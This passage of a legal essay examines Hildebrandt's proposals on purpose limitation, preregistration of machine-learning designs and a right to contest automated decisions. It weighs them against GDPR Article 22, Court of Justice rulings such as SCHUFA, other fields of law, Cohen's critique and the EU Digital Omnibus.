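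Hildebrandt concedes much of this. She says that the controller's purpose differs from the learner's task, and calls the difference "not a bug but a feature". The controller has to state a purpose that makes sense given its relationship with the person, and the data scientists then have to translate that purpose into something a machine can optimise. She also traces purpose limitation to the legality principle, under which a government may use a power only for the ends for which the law granted it. On that account, the limit comes from the need to justify power and has little to do with method. She does answer the claim that machine learning cannot work with purposes stated in advance, but her argument cannot be used to decide which purposes to allow.

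### Registering the design in advance

Hildebrandt also drew on the argument from method to make a practical proposal about what she calls P-hacking, in a chapter of *Being Profiled* (2018), which she edited with Bayamlıoğlu, Baraliuc and colleagues. If a system scores 67% on one performance measure and 98% on another, its developer will be tempted to report only the 98%. The name is a play on p-hacking in science, where researchers run many tests and publish the one that succeeds. Clare Ann Gollnick explains the statistics in the same volume. When no effect exists, a test at the usual threshold still has a 5% chance of appearing to find one. After *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which passes one half at 14 tests and reaches 64% at 20.

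Hildebrandt proposes that anyone who puts a machine-learning application on the market should preregister the research design behind it, including later updates, just as medical researchers register a trial before they run it. In the 2019 article she borrows a distinction from Hofman, Sharma and Watts, who wrote about prediction in social science. Researchers may explore freely as long as they disclose all their choices, but to claim that they have confirmed something, they must register the data preparation, model and performance measures beforehand.

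Preregistration could expose an incompatible reuse of data, though it would not make the reuse lawful. Biega and Finck observe that there is virtually no way to check whether companies' stated purposes match what they do. With preregistration, a regulator could read that a model's task was to predict clicks from private conversations, instead of relying on the privacy policy. But a platform that constantly retrains its models and runs A/B tests would produce more filings than any authority could read, so the duty to preregister would probably have to be limited to systems with serious effects.

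Hildebrandt suggested putting the duty into an updated EU Machinery Directive. The EU replaced that directive in 2023 without adding the duty. Its 2024 AI Act comes closer. It requires providers of high-risk systems to document their design choices and register the systems in a database, but not to file a design before testing it.

### Models without a fixed use

The gap between task and purpose is widest in general-purpose models. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. T, P and E are clear, but they don't show whether a customer will use the model to translate recipes or to screen job applicants. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts that developers cannot list every use at this stage. It advises them to name the type of system and the functions that are technically feasible, such as answering questions, translating or writing code.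 That is more informative than "developing AI", but it still doesn't specify what people will use the model for.

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a lawyer, want to regulate the model itself. They imagine a university hospital that records psychiatric patients who have volunteered for research, and uses the recordings to train a model to detect depression or anxiety from a person's voice. An insurer then acquires the model and runs it on calls to its hotline, or acquires the anonymised recordings and trains its own model.

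The GDPR does little about either transfer if the recordings and the model are truly anonymous, because purpose limitation applies only to personal data. The GDPR applies again when the insurer analyses a caller's voice, but the purpose for which the patients volunteered no longer limits what the insurer may do. The caller, who was never a patient, may have to consent to the analysis to get insurance at all.

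Their "purpose limitation for models" would let a developer train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. It would also require anyone who trains a model on a dataset to be able to prove what those purposes were, even if the data are now anonymous. Developers of models with dangerous potential uses would have to register with a supervisory authority. Hildebrandt's rights belong to the person whose data a company processes, but these rules would protect anyone the model might be used on.

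This would work well for the hospital, because there is one dataset, the patients know what they volunteered for, and the insurer's use is clearly different. For a language model, the first rule is either too strict or too loose. Millions of people wrote the training text for different reasons, and no single use fits them all, so the rule read literally would forbid the model altogether. If "processing language" counts as the purpose, the rule would forbid nothing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also speak of "compatible" purposes for reused training data, which is more workable but reintroduces the kind of judgement they criticise in Article 6(4).

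The legal gap may be somewhat narrower than they assume. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must assess each case. If someone can extract personal data from a model, the GDPR's limits also apply to the model. These limits are hard to enforce once a developer has published the model for anyone to download, because no regulator can find every copy.

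## The right to contest automated decisions

Purpose limitation and data minimisation restrict the data that goes into a system. Hildebrandt's remaining right covers decisions that a company makes about a person using the system's output. Its nearest equivalent in current law is Article 22 of the GDPR.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan normally qualifies, unlike showing them an ad for shoes. According to the European regulators' guidance, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome, so a decision is still covered if an employee simply approves whatever appears on the screen.

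A controller may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

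Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the regulation contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Other scholars replied that information is hardly meaningful if people cannot use it to contest a decision.

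### Why an explanation is not enough

Hildebrandt asks for a "contestable justification". An explanation describes what caused a result, while a justification gives the grounds that entitled someone to act on it. For example, describing how an applicant's data produced a low credit score may explain a loan refusal, but it doesn't show that the lender was entitled to refuse the loan because of that score.

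In this invented case, a woman applies online for €8,000. The lender's model uses logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It starts at −3.4 and adds 0.9 if a credit agency has recorded a late payment, 0.5 if the applicant moved house in the past year, and 0.6 if she lives in a postcode where many borrowers have defaulted. The total, *z*, gives the probability of default:

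*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The lender refuses anyone above 10%. All three facts apply to this applicant.

| Facts entered | *z* | Predicted risk of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −1.4 | 19.8% | Refused |
| No late payment | −2.3 | 9.1% | Accepted |
| No recent move | −1.9 | 13.0% | Refused |
| Different postcode | −2.0 | 11.9% | Refused |
| No recent move and different postcode | −2.5 | 7.6% | Accepted |

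This explanation is full enough for the applicant to recalculate her own score, but it gives no legal ground for refusing her. A lender is generally free to turn a customer away, but EU law limits that freedom, for instance by prohibiting discrimination. Under EU consumer credit law, lenders may also grant credit only to people who are likely to repay. To justify the refusal, this lender would have to argue that its records are accurate and relevant to repayment, that the model predicts well enough for applicants like her, and that the refusal does not discriminate unlawfully.

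She can dispute each of these claims. The late payment may belong to a previous tenant, and correcting that error alone would get her the loan. She might accept the record but object that she withheld payment because a phone company had overcharged her, which is weak evidence about her ability to repay. She could point out that the model does not use her income. If the postcode stands in for ethnic origin, EU equality law may require the lender to show that using it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. She would have been refused with a different postcode anyway, as the lender might reply, but the last row of the table shows that the postcode would have been decisive if she had not just moved.

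A lender can justify refusing a loan even when nobody can explain how its model reached the decision. For example, it can cite accurate figures showing that the applicant's existing debts already exceed her income. But lenders may come up with respectable reasons afterwards for decisions that their models reached on other grounds. The applicant therefore also needs some explanation of the model, to check whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

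### How the Court of Justice reads these rights

The company that calculates a score is often not the company that refuses the customer. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, who was then refused. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms and withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision, but the bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

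The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score, so a bank that weighs it against payslips and a conversation may fall outside the ruling.

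*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. According to the Viennese court that heard the dispute, the details the credit agency did disclose suggested that the customer was a good credit risk.

The Court of Justice held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. The agency may meet this duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, much as the table above does, but not by handing over a complex formula. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case.

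The judgment links explaining a decision to contesting it, because the court reasoned that people need this information to use their rights under Article 22. This brings the law close to Hildebrandt's proposal, but the agency still has to explain only how it used the data, not why the outcome was legally justified. The applicant has to build a legal argument about the outcome from that explanation, probably with a lawyer's help.

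### Why other bodies of law need help

Hildebrandt claims that competition, consumer and tort law cannot make algorithmic decisions contestable "by themselves". Her abstract doesn't discuss each area of law separately, but the loan refusal illustrates what the claim would mean for each.

Tort law fits it best. A claimant usually has to show wrongful conduct, damage and a causal link between them. Suppose the applicant borrows elsewhere and pays €600 more in interest. She knows her loss but can't prove that the false record caused it until she exercises her right of access and learns that she would have scored 9.1% without that record. The GDPR has its own claim for compensation, but the Court of Justice also required proof of damage and causation for that claim in a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the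 market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to obtain evidence, but it compensates only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it doesn't cover the extra interest.

Under the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, a consumer or consumer association must show that a trader misled people, pressured them or otherwise fell short of professional diligence, in a way likely to distort the decisions of an average consumer or an average member of the group it targeted. A lender that steers people in financial trouble towards its most expensive product might be doing this. Nobody outside the company can easily tell, because each person sees only their own offer. People can obtain their own profiles through access requests, and an association that collects enough of them may find the pattern. Purpose limitation also helps because a company that told customers it would use their data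 for one purpose and then pursued another has given the association evidence that it misled them.

Consumer law can also directly provide a right to contest automated decisions. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, a borrower whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically can ask for human intervention, a comprehensible explanation and a review of the decision. Hildebrandt could reasonably reply that legislators have put her primitive into a consumer statute, but then her claim is about which rights people need and has little bearing on which branch of law must contain them.

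Competition law is the least useful to the applicant, because most lenders are not dominant. An authority that alleges abuse of dominance has to define a market and show that the company dominates it and that its conduct is abusive. The authority can demand internal documents, so it relies less on individuals' right of access. But it may lack a standard for judging a company's use of data unfair when the service is free, and data protection law can supply one.

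### *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, used the GDPR in this way. In February 2019 it prohibited Facebook from combining users' accounts with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites unless users freely agreed. The authority considered Facebook's terms an abuse of the company's dominant position, largely because they breached the GDPR. Meta objected that a competition authority had no power to decide whether the terms breached the GDPR.

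The Court of Justice disagreed in C-252/21, the July 2023 judgment that also dealt with paid alternatives to tracking. A competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs to in order to establish an abuse. It must cooperate with the data protection authorities and cannot depart from a decision they have made about the same conduct. The court reasoned that access to personal data had become a significant parameter of competition, so leaving data protection out of the analysis would ignore economic reality. Meta withdrew its remaining appeal in October 2024, after giving users more control over whether it combined their data.

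An earlier stage of the case complicates this apparently strong support for Hildebrandt. In June 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice provisionally upheld the Bundeskartellamt's order on a different ground. The judges objected that users had no choice between a Facebook personalised with outside data and one based only on their activity on Facebook itself. Whether the terms breached the GDPR was not decisive. Competition law could therefore produce much the same result with its own concepts, at least against a company this dominant.

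The case also did not make any algorithmic decision contestable. Users gained a choice about how Meta combined their data, but received no reasons for anything Meta had decided about them. The dependence is also mutual, because the GDPR's consent rules had been in force for months when a competition authority with a strong case and the will to bring it enforced them against Facebook.

### The objection from scale

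Julie Cohen has become a severe critic of privacy law built on individual rights. In *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, a Knight Institute essay written in 2021 as the US Congress considered several privacy bills, she argues that such rights "cannot meaningfully discipline networked processes that operate at scale". People assert them one at a time, after engineers have designed the system. A user who changes settings on a dashboard has no power over the technical and commercial arrangements behind it, and a company can often infer the data the user has withheld.

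Cohen accepts that individual control makes sense in one-to-one dealings, such as a patient's consent to treatment. She thinks it has failed where the interests at stake are collective, as in land use and the ethics of medical research. She prefers a comparison with product safety. Someone who sits on an office chair relies on specifications for its materials and manufacture, backed by regulators and tort law, and does not negotiate with the manufacturer about whether it will hold.

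Lending illustrates the objection. If a lender wrongly refuses 5,000 people a year, and 2% of them contest the decision and win, 100 people get their loans and 4,900 do not. The next year, the same model will make the same mistakes unless the lender looks for a common cause.

Hildebrandt has a good answer to Cohen for two of her three rights, data minimisation and purpose limitation. Cohen mainly criticises bills that let people consent or opt out, but these two rights bind a company whether or not anyone objects, and a regulator can enforce them across a whole database. The two scholars also agree on more than this dispute suggests. Cohen warns that antitrust measures that open a dominant company's data to others will make privacy worse unless lawmakers combine them with privacy rules. Hildebrandt could have used this point in her own argument about competition law.

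The right to contest is more open to criticism because someone has to bring each challenge. Hildebrandt can reply that the prohibition in *SCHUFA* also protects people who never complain, and that the precedent set by one person's case changed the legal position of every agency whose scores lenders rely on heavily. People can also act together. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, describes how Uber drivers requested their data to defend their rights as workers. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts through automated decisions with little more than symbolic human involvement.

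These answers only partly meet the objection. Precedents and prohibitions need regulators to enforce them, and the drivers had a union and lawyers. A right to contest seems best suited to finding and proving faults in a system. Correcting them for everyone usually takes an authority that can order a company to change the system.

### Banning some targeting outright

Legislators can also forbid a practice, so that nobody has to contest it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, prohibits platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data. It also bans ads based on profiling when the platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Both bans apply even if the user explicitly consents.

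In 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, which could reveal sensitive information about them. It did so after civil society groups complained to the European Commission, and no individual user had to show that an ad had harmed them.

Bans work less well where a practice is harmful only in some circumstances. A platform may still use signs of unemployment or debt to target loan ads if it complies with the GDPR. A ban on credit scoring would be hard to reconcile with lenders' duty to check whether borrowers can repay. The Digital Services Act takes its definitions of profiling and sensitive data from the GDPR. Bans therefore reduce how much people must rely on individual rights, but they have the same legal foundation as those rights.

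### The Digital Omnibus

That foundation may change under the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Its stated aim is to simplify the EU's digital rules and make European companies more competitive. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate, records the Commission's assurance that it did not intend to weaken existing protections.

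The Commission's version of Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups that opposes the package, expects automation to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human review to become a formality. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so the woman refused a loan could still object, but she could no longer argue that the lender should not have automated the decision.

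Another change could do more to weaken the protections Hildebrandt relies on. A separate EDRi paper (2026) criticises new grounds on which companies could refuse or delay requests for access to personal data. The Commission wants to prevent abuse of these requests, including for purposes unrelated to data protection. But gathering evidence for a lawsuit or an employment dispute might count as such a purpose, and both the tort claim and the drivers' cases depend on access.

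The Commission proposed letting AI developers rely on their legitimate interests to train models on personal data, subject to safeguards and a right to object. The proposal would also widen the definition of scientific research, and EDRi fears that commercial AI developers could then reuse data on a large scale under the GDPR's research exception. A right to object has the weakness Cohen identified in consent, because it is unclear what withdrawing data means once a model has been trained on them.

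Support comes mainly from business. Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* reported that CCIA Europe, a lobby group for companies such as Google and Amazon, wanted an even more ambitious review, and that the centre-right EPP, the largest group in the European Parliament, welcomed the plan. A coalition of civil society groups, consumer associations, trade unions, academics and some companies opposes it. In a joint appeal, published in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), they argue that the changes would weaken fundamental rights and make the law more complicated and less certain. Lokke Moerel argued in 2016 for abandoning purpose limitation, but White reports that Moerel thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training would create more problems than they solve.

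The member states have moved away from parts of the proposal. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22 and the new definition of research. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the position the governments agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, together with the right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had complained, from the opposite side to EDRi, that the governments were giving more power of interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

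Parliament has not yet agreed its position, so negotiations on a final text cannot start. noyb, the campaign group that Max Schrems founded, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions alone in its *Ranking*. In October, Rudl reported that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, after the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders had set. In December 2026, Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that divisions within the EPP had paused the talks in Parliament. Article 22 therefore remains in force as the Court of Justice interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.
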